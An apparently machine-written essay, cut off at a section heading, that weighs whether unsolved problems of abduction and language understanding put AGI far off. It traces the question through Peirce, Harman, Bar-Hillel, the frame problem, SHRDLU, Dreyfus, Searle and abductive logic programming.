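# Whether unsolved problems in reasoning and language put artificial general intelligence far off

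## What the argument claims, and what abduction is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build one, and some doubt that anyone will. People reason from evidence to an explanation, which philosophers call abduction, and understand ordinary language, including what a speaker leaves unsaid. They do both all day with little effort. Some critics have long argued that AGI is far off because nobody knows how to make a machine do either. Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a recent book-length version of this argument. How good the argument is depends on what "abduction" and "understanding" mean, and on how a gap in present knowledge could support a prediction about when AGI will arrive.

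### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence requires abduction and language understanding.
2. Nobody knows how to build abduction or language understanding into a machine.
3. Present methods, even with more data and more computing power, will not produce them.
4. The missing ideas will take a long time to find.
5. So AGI is distant.

A reviewer of Larson's book for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, summarizes his case as follows: human-level intelligence requires abductive inference, no one knows how to program abductive inference, and therefore computers do not have human-level intelligence. This conclusion describes only current computers. Predicting when computers might reach human-level intelligence also requires assumptions about what present methods will yield and how long the alternatives will take.

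Someone can reject any one of the four premises and keep the other three. One premise is that general intelligence requires abduction. Igor Douven's *Abduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011, revised 2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists tend to agree that people often reason this way in everyday life. But a system that can do people's work need not do it the way people do. Chess programs beat every human player without thinking about chess as humans do. The Independent Institute's reviewer also complains that Larson uses the word, whose meaning is unsettled, as a catch-all for human intelligence. If "abduction" just means whatever makes people intelligent, the premise is true by definition and gives researchers nothing to build or test for.

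The claim that nobody knows how to build these abilities is different from the claim that present methods will not produce them. Engineers make a language model by training a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, to predict text. The training process changes the settings until the predictions improve, so nobody has to know how to program the abilities that result. A person can therefore accept that no one could write down a procedure for abduction and still expect training to produce it. Someone could also think that training will fail but that a neglected approach, already described in writing, would work.

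The fourth premise is about time, and the other three don't support it, because we can't tell how long an idea will take to find just from the fact that it is missing. Support would have to come from other evidence, such as how long comparable ideas took to find, how many people are looking, and how fast their tools are improving. Someone could accept the first three premises and still expect AGI within ten years because they expect the missing idea to be found soon.

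The argument also needs all four premises to be true, so a reader who finds each one fairly convincing may still have to find the whole argument rather less so. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. AGI could still be far off even if the argument fails, because cost, law or a shortage of chips could also delay it.

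### Never, not by present methods, not soon

Critics of AI can be arguing that no machine will ever reason abductively or understand language, that present methods cannot get there, or that nobody will get there soon, and different pages of the same book can support different conclusions. Larson's subtitle is *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, but the Independent Institute's reviewer finds no solid argument in the book for impossibility and suggests that "Don't" would be more exact than "Can't". On the reviewer's reading, Larson's explicit target is the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, and he worries that research is on a dead-end track. Denying inevitability is a very weak claim, since a person could deny it and still put the chance of AGI by next year at 90%.

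Only the claim that AGI will never arrive implies the other two conclusions, that present methods will fail and that AGI is a long way off. If present methods fail, a different method may succeed the year after. AGI could also be a long way off because present methods are the right ones but slow.

The three claims also need different evidence. To show that no machine could ever do abduction, a critic needs a reason that holds for every possible machine, and presumably an account of what brains have that machines must lack. To show that present methods cannot do it, the critic needs an account of what those methods can and cannot learn, and must define "present", because the methods keep changing. To show that machines will not do it soon, the critic needs a forecast. When today's best system fails a test, that is some evidence about present methods, weaker evidence about dates, and hardly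 any evidence about what is possible in principle.

### Two senses of understanding

The word "understand" is similarly loose. In one sense, a system understands a remark if it responds as a competent person would. It can answer questions about the remark, act on it, and tell when it is sarcastic. In another sense, understanding is an inner state, a grasp of meaning that may or may not lie behind the right answers. The review of Larson uses both senses. The reviewer writes of the inability of modern AI systems "to understand, in the true sense of the word", which refers to the inner state. The reviewer also reports that for Larson the only true AI is a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell from their answers alone which is which.

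If AGI is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, then it arrives when such a system works, whatever is going on inside it. A lack of understanding affects the date only if it shows up in the system's work. A critic may reasonably argue that it will, because a system with no real grasp of meaning will go wrong on cases unlike those it learned from. That is a claim about performance, so tests can bear on it. A critic who grants the performance but denies the understanding may be right, and the question may matter a great deal for other reasons, but it doesn't change when AGI arrives.

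### Deduction, induction and abduction

Philosophers usually sort inferences into three kinds. Suppose a woman opens her curtains in the morning and looks at the street.

In *deduction*, she knows that rain always wets this street and that it rained at six, and she concludes that the street got wet at six. If her premises are true, her conclusion must be true.

She reasons by *induction* when she notes that the street was wet on 27 of the last 30 mornings and concludes that it will probably be wet tomorrow. She relies only on the count and has no view about why the street gets wet.

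An example of abduction is a woman concluding that it rained because she sees that the street is wet. She heard nothing in the night, but rain would explain the wet street better than anything else she can think of.

The second and third conclusions go beyond what the premises contain, and neither is guaranteed. Douven distinguishes abduction from induction by its appeal to explanation. Induction relies only on observed frequencies, while abduction may use them but also relies on what would explain them. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour, and who infers that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the observations, is reasoning abductively even though the inference also uses statistics.

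More information can undo an abduction. Suppose the woman then notices that the roofs and the parked cars are dry. Rain is no longer the best explanation, so she should give it up, even though nothing she saw earlier has turned out to be false. Logicians call such inferences non-monotonic. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid no matter what premises anyone adds.

Philosophers dispute where the border between induction and abduction lies, and the dispute matters for claims about what machines can do. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, the principal thesis of a 1965 paper by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman is that warranted generalisation from counted cases is a special case of reasoning to the best explanation. Some critics accept that machines do induction but deny that they do abduction. If Harman was right, either a machine that generalises soundly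 is already doing some abduction, or what it does only resembles induction. Critics can take the second option, but it is a stronger claim than the one they began with and needs its own argument.

### Peirce's schema

The word "abduction" in this sense comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who worked on the idea for some fifty years and changed his mind about it more than once. His best-known statement of its form is in Peirce's *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903), part of a lecture. Slightly reworded, it goes:

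- An observer meets a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect A.

Here C is the wet street and A is rain in the night. If the last line were "so A is true", the argument would commit the fallacy that logicians call affirming the consequent. From "if A, then C" and C, nothing follows about A, because something else may have caused C. A street-cleaning lorry or a burst water main would also have left the street wet. Peirce knew this, and wrote that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally". He held that a weak argument is still logical as long as it is not presented as stronger than it is.

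Even the modest conclusion does not follow from the two premises. In *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, the philosopher Mousa Mohammadian repeats an example from earlier critics. If someone were going to pay him a million dollars to write his paper, he would write it as a matter of course. He is writing it, but that gives nobody a reason to take the idea of the payment seriously. The schema leaves out how plausible A was to begin with and how it compares with its rivals. A probability calculation can account for both when the figures are available.

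### Generating hypotheses and choosing among them

A harder problem is that the schema does not make clear which part of the reasoning it describes. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, quotes two of Peirce's descriptions of abduction, which refer to different tasks. In one place he calls it the "process of forming an explanatory hypothesis", and in another the "process of choosing a hypothesis".

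Peirce also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that Peirce's own schema doesn't introduce one. According to Douven's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the objection is that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before drawing the inference. Peirce had noticed this himself, remarking in the 1903 lecture that nobody can conjecture A until its whole content is present in that premise. One defence of Peirce is that A may occur to the reasoner in the premise and the conclusion at the same moment. Mohammadian thinks this helps only a little, since A could still have come earlier and from some other source. In any case, the schema leaves out how anyone comes up with A. For example, knowing that gravitation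 would explain why the apple falls doesn't explain how Newton came to think of gravitation.

Peirce thought that hypotheses come from instinct. A physicist who meets something new in the laboratory could, in principle, attribute it to the positions of the planets, or to a mystical word that the dowager empress of China happened to pronounce a year ago. Peirce reckoned that there were "trillions of trillions" of possible hypotheses, of which only one is true, and yet the physicist gets close after a dozen guesses at most. He concluded that people have a faculty for guessing, which is wrong more often than right but not overwhelmingly so. However, he also thought that reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled, which instinct is not, so it is hard to see how abduction can be inference at all if it is instinctive guessing. His answer is also not much use to an engineer, because it doesn't supply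 a procedure to program.

Other readers of Peirce take abduction to be the ranking of existing hypotheses to decide which to test first. The ranking is economic, with preference given to the hypothesis that takes the least money, time, thought and energy to check. Mohammadian, who thinks that abduction in Peirce covers both guessing and ranking, illustrates the ranking with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson. In 1964 and 1965 their antenna kept picking up a faint noise even when it pointed at empty sky. They could check whether New York City was the source just by turning the antenna towards it. Evicting the pigeons that had nested in the antenna and cleaning up after them took more work, and ruling out a recent atomic test near Hawaii took a long period of observation. None of these was the source. They had ranked and tested their hypotheses sensibly, but the right one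 was not among them. It came up in a casual conversation, when they heard of theoretical work which predicted that the Big Bang should have left a uniform faint heat throughout space. This heat was the source of the noise.

Harman's 1965 paper gave the choice among hypotheses its modern name, inference to the best explanation. A reasoner starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and infers that it is true. Because Harman's reasoner ends with a belief, rather than the suspicion worth testing that Peirce described, the standard is high. In the passage that opens the relevant chapter of *Inferring and Explaining*, Harman says the inference is warranted only if the reasoner can reject all the alternative hypotheses. Peter Lipton, whose book on the subject reached its second edition in 2004, combined generating and choosing hypotheses in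 a two-stage account, in which the reasoner first generates a limited set of plausible candidates and then selects the best of them. Salimi and colleagues base their definition on Lipton's and call the stages hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection.

How much selection depends on generation becomes plain once someone writes the rule down. Douven gives the textbook version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ, infer the truth of whichever Hᵢ best explains E. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that this may only pick the best of a bad lot. If the woman at the window has thought of rain and of a cleaning lorry, and the cause was a burst main, then the most careful comparison in the world will give her a wrong answer. She could add a catch-all to her list,

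Hₙ₊₁ = ¬H₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Hₙ,

which here reads "neither rain nor a lorry". Now something on the list has to be true, and in this case it is the catch-all. But it predicts nothing in particular, so it will hardly rank as an explanation, and it won't tell her to ring the water company. Philosophers have proposed more cautious rules. Alan Musgrave and Lipton would have her accept the best candidate only if it is also good enough, and Theo Kuipers would have her conclude only that it is closer to the truth than its rivals. Both rules protect her from believing too much, and neither puts the burst main on her list.

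A machine's success at one stage is therefore no evidence that it will succeed at the other. A program might choose well among a doctor's ten suggested diagnoses but never propose one of its own. Another might generate hundreds of ingenious explanations but be unable to identify which ones deserve belief. Salimi and colleagues find that current research calls both kinds of task abduction, with some experimenters asking a model to pick an explanation from a fixed list and others asking it to write one from scratch.

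So "nobody knows how to build abduction" is two claims, one about selecting hypotheses and one about generating them. For selection, people can at least name criteria, such as simplicity, generality and fit with established theories, although Douven warns that none of these is well understood. Selection may also need no special kind of reasoning. Peirce believed that good abduction has its own kind of correctness, not reducible to deductive validity or inductive strength, but an entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, questions whether he ever argued for this convincingly. If he was wrong, a machine that is competent at deduction and induction may already have what it needs to choose between hypotheses. The claim about generation looks stronger, at least if "know how" means being able to state a procedure.

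### Why language calls for abduction

A girl is wheeling her bicycle out of the front door when her father says, "The street's wet." She can see that for herself. He means that she should ride carefully, but she can't learn that from a dictionary or the grammar of the sentence. She has to work out why he would say this to her at that moment, and a warning explains it better than a wish to describe the road. If she had been holding a watering can instead, the same words would have meant that she didn't need to use it.

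This is abduction, in which the remark is the surprising fact and the speaker's intention is the explanation. Douven reports that a number of writers on language treat interpretation in general as an inference to the best explanation of why a speaker said those words in that setting. Several of them think that hearers use the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark taken literally would break a maxim, because it is off topic or too obvious to be worth saying, the hearer looks for a meaning that would make it sensible. Trust in what people tell us may work similarly. On one account, the best explanation of why someone says something is normally that they have good grounds for believing it. Hearers are seldom aware of reasoning like this, so if it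 happens, it is mostly unconscious.

The doorway example involves both stages. The girl has to think of the possibility that her father is warning her, and prefer it to the other things he could have meant. Her conclusion is as easy to overturn as the one about rain. If she had just asked him whether the street was dry yet, his remark would be an answer and perhaps nothing more.

If these writers are right, the two abilities in the argument's first premise are linked, because a machine that cannot do abduction will miss what people mean. A critic can therefore use failures of language as evidence of a failure to reason. The link can also count against the critic, because a machine that reliably works out what people mean, in situations unlike any it has met before, is doing at least this kind of abduction, whether or not anyone knows how.

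## 1950 to 1980: language and common sense as early objections

Conversation is a demanding test because understanding a speaker may require any piece of everyday knowledge. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the guessing game now called the Turing test. He liked typed questions because they could cover almost any human activity. One of his imagined judges asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then a sum, then a chess move. Another asks why a poet shouldn't compare someone to a winter's day, since Christmas is a winter's day and nobody minds being compared to it. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, which someone who had only memorised the poem would struggle to say.

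Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program had done this by 2000, though language models did in the 2020s. He thought the main difficulty was writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might write the roughly 10⁹ digits needed, provided they threw nothing away. This seemed slow, so he suggested writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it. He expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. Over the next thirty years, critics mostly attacked machines whose knowledge and rules people would write by hand, and paid much less attention to machines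 that would be taught.

### Promises of the 1950s and 1960s

On 14 November 1957, the economist Herbert Simon gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. The talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon and Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", and that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Their evidence included a program that found proofs in mathematics and one that learned to tell two printed characters apart, but they admitted that successful examples were very few. A computer did not beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997, thirty years later than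 they had predicted (Conversable Economist blog, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Their largest claim was that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, and they gave no date for this except "in a visible future".

Some of the famous predictions look less extreme in context. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem-solving, so he may not have meant anything like AGI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky was plainer in 1967, writing that within a generation "the problem of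 creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Muehlhauser also notes that most early publications in the field gave no date, and that doubters may have had less reason to write one down. A 1972 survey collected estimates from 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

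### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The early optimism first met the difficulties of ordinary language in machine translation. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had only 250 words and six rules of grammar, but it led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

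Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation, tried to show that computers could not produce high-quality translations without human help. His 1960 paper, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses a short story in which little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

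His colleagues had hoped that the surrounding words would settle such cases. In 1949 the American scientist Warren Weaver had suggested, in a memorandum that started much of the field, that a reader can always work out what an ambiguous word means by seeing enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers but that Weaver had no right to assume it of machines. The story about John gives no sizes, but the reader already knows that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen. Adding more of the story wouldn't help a machine that lacked this knowledge. Bar-Hillel gave another example of how little the neighbouring words might help. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the French word *plume* for "The pen was in the inkstand", but will then wrongly choose it for "The inkstand was in the pen".

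Colleagues regularly asked Bar-Hillel why the machine could not simply be given the knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He supported this with an example about chairs. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store all these facts but infer them as needed. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might do so too, but said that no one had made a serious proposal for getting it to draw such inferences in the same circumstances as a person. His argument therefore depends more on the difficulty of using facts than on the difficulty of storing them.

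He concluded that fully automatic high-quality translation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". He did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, and thought a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, a translation service could match a qualified human only if a person corrected its output. He wanted researchers to accept this and build useful aids for translators.

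He also warned them against taking comfort in partial success. Multiplying the dictionary options for each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence might give tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settled sixteen of the words and left three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, renderings would remain. He thought the remaining work would take many times the effort already spent, even though the task looked nearly finished, and that a few per cent of the work could never be done.

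Bar-Hillel's claims differed in strength. "Not in the foreseeable future" is a forecast, while "no imaginable program" is a claim about what is possible. By 1962 he had settled on the stronger claim, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators" (Bar-Hillel, 1962). His evidence was that nobody had a workable scheme for common-sense inference. That supports the forecast fairly well, at least for the next decade or so, but it doesn't rule out a scheme nobody had yet thought of.

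Many experts agreed with the weaker version. Oettinger (1963), a machine translation researcher, accepted the main outlines of the critique. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and generally an optimist about computers, wrote that year that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon adds that this step "may take some time and significant innovation".

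In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American government agencies had set up to review the field, reported that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that it saw no immediate prospect of any. According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser cites, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The committee's reasons were mostly practical. It compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost, and judged the humans better overall. Losing the funding would have slowed the field whether or not the philosophical case against it was sound, so the slowdown after 1966 is poor evidence that Bar-Hillel was right.

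### What translation systems do with such sentences now

A current language model translating John's story into French will normally choose *parc*, the word for a playpen. This proves little, because textbooks have discussed the sentence for sixty years and the answer was probably in the model's training data. Less famous sentences make better tests. *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) compared 11 systems on 63 items that depended on an ambiguous word. On average, the systems got 72% right, and the best got 87.3% (55 of 63). The systems did better on grammar, and five of them made no mistakes on the 20 items with phrasal verbs.

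Two years later, *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) described systems that matched human translators in some evaluations but still made errors that ruined the meaning. One system translated a complicated English sentence into Czech correctly, including the endings of the foreign names, except for a pronoun that required common sense. In another case, a translated contract used the same term for both parties, so readers could not tell which party owed what to the other.

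Researchers have also collected sentences of this kind in Common MT, a Chinese-to-English translation test with 200 sentences containing ambiguous words and 800 with ambiguous grammar. Translated word for word, one sentence has an army "eating up" an enemy division, and the translator has to recognize that the army destroyed it. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) still described the test as challenging for language models. All these studies tested systems older than the models of 2026, so the results probably understate what machines can do now.

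Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world and that the dictionaries and programs of 1960 did not supply it, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write that knowledge down. Modern systems learn to translate from very large collections of text, and in doing so learn enough about boxes, pens and armies to choose the right word most of the time. Weaver's idea also worked better than Bar-Hillel expected. The words around "pen" are not sufficient by themselves, but they help a lot when a system can combine them with patterns from a huge number of other sentences. Bar-Hillel's forecast of "not in the foreseeable future" was correct for several decades, but "no imaginable program" was wrong unless he meant a program that never makes this kind of mistake, a standard that human translators would also fail.

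### The frame problem

Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine could draw the inferences it needs and leave the rest alone. Researchers who tried to write common sense down in formal logic met a version of the same difficulty. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a plan will work. One of their examples is a phone call. A man has a telephone and a phone book, and the woman he wants to speak to is at home. He plans to look up her number and dial it. Call the starting situation s₀ and the situation after he has looked up the number s₁. The program has these facts and rules:

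- In s₀, he has a telephone.
- In s₀, she is at home.
- If he looks up her number, he then knows it.
- If she is at home and he has a telephone, then dialling her number puts them in conversation.

The plan obviously works, but the program can't prove it. The man dials in s₁, after looking up the number, so the last rule applies only if he has a telephone and she is at home in s₁. The program has both facts for s₀ but no rule for concluding that they still hold in s₁. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

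A program with n possible actions and m facts that could change may need as many as m × n such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that comes to 100,000 statements, nearly all of which record that an action leaves a fact unchanged. The frame problem, in its original form, was how to represent this information concisely. McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing what each action changes and having the program presume that everything else stays the same. Logicians later developed versions of this idea that are adequate for many purposes.

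Elsewhere in the paper, McCarthy and Hayes discussed a difficulty that better notation does not remove, which is that the rule about dialling has exceptions. The page may be missing from the book, someone may have inked out the number, the phone system may be out of order, or the woman may have fallen ill. A programmer can exclude each exception and then think of more. McCarthy and Hayes proposed that a program should conclude only that the call will *normally* succeed, and withdraw the conclusion if it learns of something that would prevent this. This is non-monotonic reasoning, like that of the woman who gives up the idea of rain when she sees dry roofs. They warned that their proposal was very tentative and might prove useless.

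The difficulty is recognising which known facts would prevent the call. In a 1984 essay the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a series of imaginary robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon and comes with it. The robot had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out what followed from it. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot checks whether each consequence matters and sets aside those that don't, but there are thousands of them, and the bomb goes off while it is still working.

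By this stage the question is how a reasoner finds the few relevant facts among everything it knows without first examining all of them. Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for this broader question, and Jerry Fodor later based his case against computational theories of abduction on it. It is most acute for a program that stores its knowledge as separate sentences and searches through them, and whether other designs avoid it is an empirical question.

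McCarthy and Hayes mentioned that researchers might avoid all these problems by simulating natural selection and letting intelligent programs evolve, without anyone understanding how they worked. They thought this might succeed but considered it dangerous, because such a program could get out of control, and they expected their own approach to succeed sooner. McCarthy did not infer much about timing from the lack of a solution. In 1977, according to Muehlhauser, he said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which would take "five to 500 years".

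### SHRDLU's small world

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970, seemed to show that a machine could understand English after all. A user typed sentences about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table, and the program answered in English and moved the objects with a simulated arm. If the user asked for a red block that had something on top of it, SHRDLU first cleared the top. If the user typed "it", the program worked out which object was likely meant and stated its assumption. It could also give the reason for an earlier move and learn a new word, such as "steeple", from a definition in terms of blocks.

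SHRDLU went well beyond the translation programs of the time and dealt with some of the difficulties Bar-Hillel had described. It could use facts about sizes and positions to interpret a sentence because Winograd had put all of those facts into it. The frame problem hardly arose, since only the arm moved anything and the program kept a complete record of the table.

These conveniences also kept the method from extending to anything much larger. Winograd wrote out the meaning of each word by hand as a small procedure for dealing with blocks. A word like "support" has one use on the table, but elsewhere a person can support a football team, a family or a theory. Adding these uses would mean adding what people know about teams, families and theories, and each addition could interfere with the existing procedures. Nor could anyone give the program a complete record of the world. Danny Hillis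 visited the same university's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found the field booming. He later recalled that by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". Muehlhauser found similar accounts in several histories. By the mid-1970s, if not earlier, most researchers had stopped expecting general intelligence soon.

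### Dreyfus on skill and context

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that successes like SHRDLU's stayed small because programmers wrongly assumed that skilled behaviour follows rules, which experts apply without being aware of them, and that the world consists of separate facts to which the rules apply. He made this argument in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

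A good chess player sees that one side of the board looks weak without first working through thousands of moves, and only then starts to calculate. The player may be unable to say what made it look weak, and Dreyfus saw no reason to believe that hidden rules lay behind the judgment. Rules also need interpreting. "Stop at a red light" doesn't tell a driver what to do when a fault makes the red and green lights come on together. A further rule might cover that case, but it would have exceptions of its own, and so would any rule for handling those. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are always already in some situation, where their bodies, needs and habits make some things matter to them, so they don't have to look for a rule to apply.

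No list of facts made in advance will include everything that might matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age and past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to a plant that grows near the track, or the jockey may have quarrelled with the owner that morning, and either could decide the race. A person who hears about the quarrel sees that it could affect the race. In Dreyfus's view, this ability depends on a familiarity with human life that nobody can turn into a list of statements.

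Turing had answered part of this argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, and the faulty traffic light is his example, but he denied that people therefore can't be machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which are regularities in how the body works. People may well obey such laws in everything they do. The same distinction applies to a neural network. The computer does exact arithmetic at every step, but none of the steps is a rule about traffic lights or racehorses. If training can produce a sense of what matters, nobody has to be able to write it down.

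Dreyfus's argument is strong against programs built from explicit rules and facts, but much weaker against programs that learn. Muehlhauser reread the 1965 report and found that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when the context shows he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. He judges that the report, read in this narrower way, was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, though AI researchers of the time hardly answered it. They would have made better forecasts if they had listened, but they could not have learned from the report how long it would take to find a better method.

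### Searle's Chinese Room

Dreyfus expected computers to fail at tasks that need understanding. In his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle supposed that they would succeed, and argued that they would still understand nothing. He imagines a man who knows English but no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. He uses the rule book to work out which characters to write down and pass back, going only by the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

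The best-known answer is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and wouldn't be expected to understand Chinese by himself. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, including the rule book and the man's notes. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, but he still doesn't know what any of the characters mean. Defenders of the reply say that this assumes what Searle has to prove, because the memorised program might amount to a second mind that understands Chinese, even though the English-speaking man who carries it out has no access to what it understands. The two sides have no agreed way to check, because the thought experiment is designed so that the written answers would be the same whether or not anything understood Chinese.

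Searle's Chinese room argument can't set a limit on what machines will do, because it assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If he is right, the room lacks understanding, but people outside couldn't discover this by asking more questions. Searle argued that a program alone is not sufficient for understanding, but he did not rule out machines that understand. He regarded the brain as a kind of machine, and thought that an artificial one with the same causal powers would understand as people do. The argument also gives no basis for estimating when a machine that answers as well as the room might become available.

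## 1980 to 2010: programs for abduction, and the claim that none could work at scale

Searle assumes that someone has written the room's rule book. In the 1970s and 1980s, other researchers were trying to write parts of such a book, including rules for abduction. Many wanted programs that could diagnose, since a doctor who names a disease is reasoning from symptoms to a cause. An early example was INTERNIST-I, which Harry Pople, Randolph Miller and Jack Myers built for internal medicine. A paper by Tom Bylander and three colleagues at Ohio State University, included in *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1991), describes how it worked. The program had lists of diseases and symptoms, and links between them with information about probabilities. Once a disease outscored its competitors by a set margin, the program made it a permanent part of the diagnosis.

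By the early 1980s, people knew how to program one kind of abduction, in which the program selects an explanation from a list. But the programmers supplied the list, and nobody knew whether the method would still work if the program's knowledge grew from one branch of medicine to everything an adult knows.

### Logic programs that can make assumptions

An ordinary logic program consists of facts and if-then rules. To answer a question, the computer works backwards. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question and then tries to prove the rule's conditions, and it gives up if it reaches a condition that it can't prove. In abductive logic programming, which Antonis Kakas, Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni described in a 1992 survey, the computer may assume some of the conditions that it can't prove. The programmer supplies:

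- a background theory P, made up of rules and facts;
- a set A of permitted hypotheses, which the computer may assume;
- a set IC of integrity constraints, which no acceptable explanation may break.

Given an observation G, the computer looks for a set of hypotheses Δ, taken from A, such that P and Δ together imply G, are consistent, and satisfy IC. Programmers usually also require that Δ contain no unnecessary hypotheses.

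For the wet street, the background theory might have three rules: the street is wet if it rained, if a sprinkler was on, or if a pipe burst. It also includes one fact, that the roofs are dry. The permitted hypotheses are rain, the sprinkler and the burst pipe. The only constraint is that it can't have rained if the roofs are dry.

The computer starts from "the street is wet" and finds the rule about rain. It can't prove that it rained, but it is allowed to assume so and does. This assumption violates the constraint, so the computer drops it. It then tries the sprinkler and the burst pipe, neither of which violates the constraint, and returns them as two separate explanations. It doesn't combine them because either one alone would explain the wet street. Without the fact about the roofs, the computer would have returned rain as well, so adding a fact can remove a conclusion, as abduction requires.

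The method finds possible explanations, but it needs a further rule to choose the best one. In a common teaching example, the background theory describes how the bacterium *E. coli* feeds on the sugar lactose. The bacterium needs two enzymes to do this, and it makes them when glucose is low and lactose is high, or when both are at a medium level. The computer may assume any level for either sugar, but not two levels for the same sugar. Given that the bacterium is feeding on lactose, the computer works out both combinations of levels. The theory also has a rule that low glucose causes a low temperature, so a low temperature reading would favour the combination with low glucose.

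A program like this can return a combination of hypotheses that nobody has written down. With 20 permitted hypotheses, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets. In a weak sense this is hypothesis generation, and in a large circuit or a living cell the right combination may surprise an expert. But each hypothesis in the set was in the program before it ran. If the programmer didn't think of street-cleaning lorries, the program won't propose them. Frankfurt had made the same complaint about Peirce's schema, and Larson later dismissed all such programs.

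### The cheapest reading of a sentence

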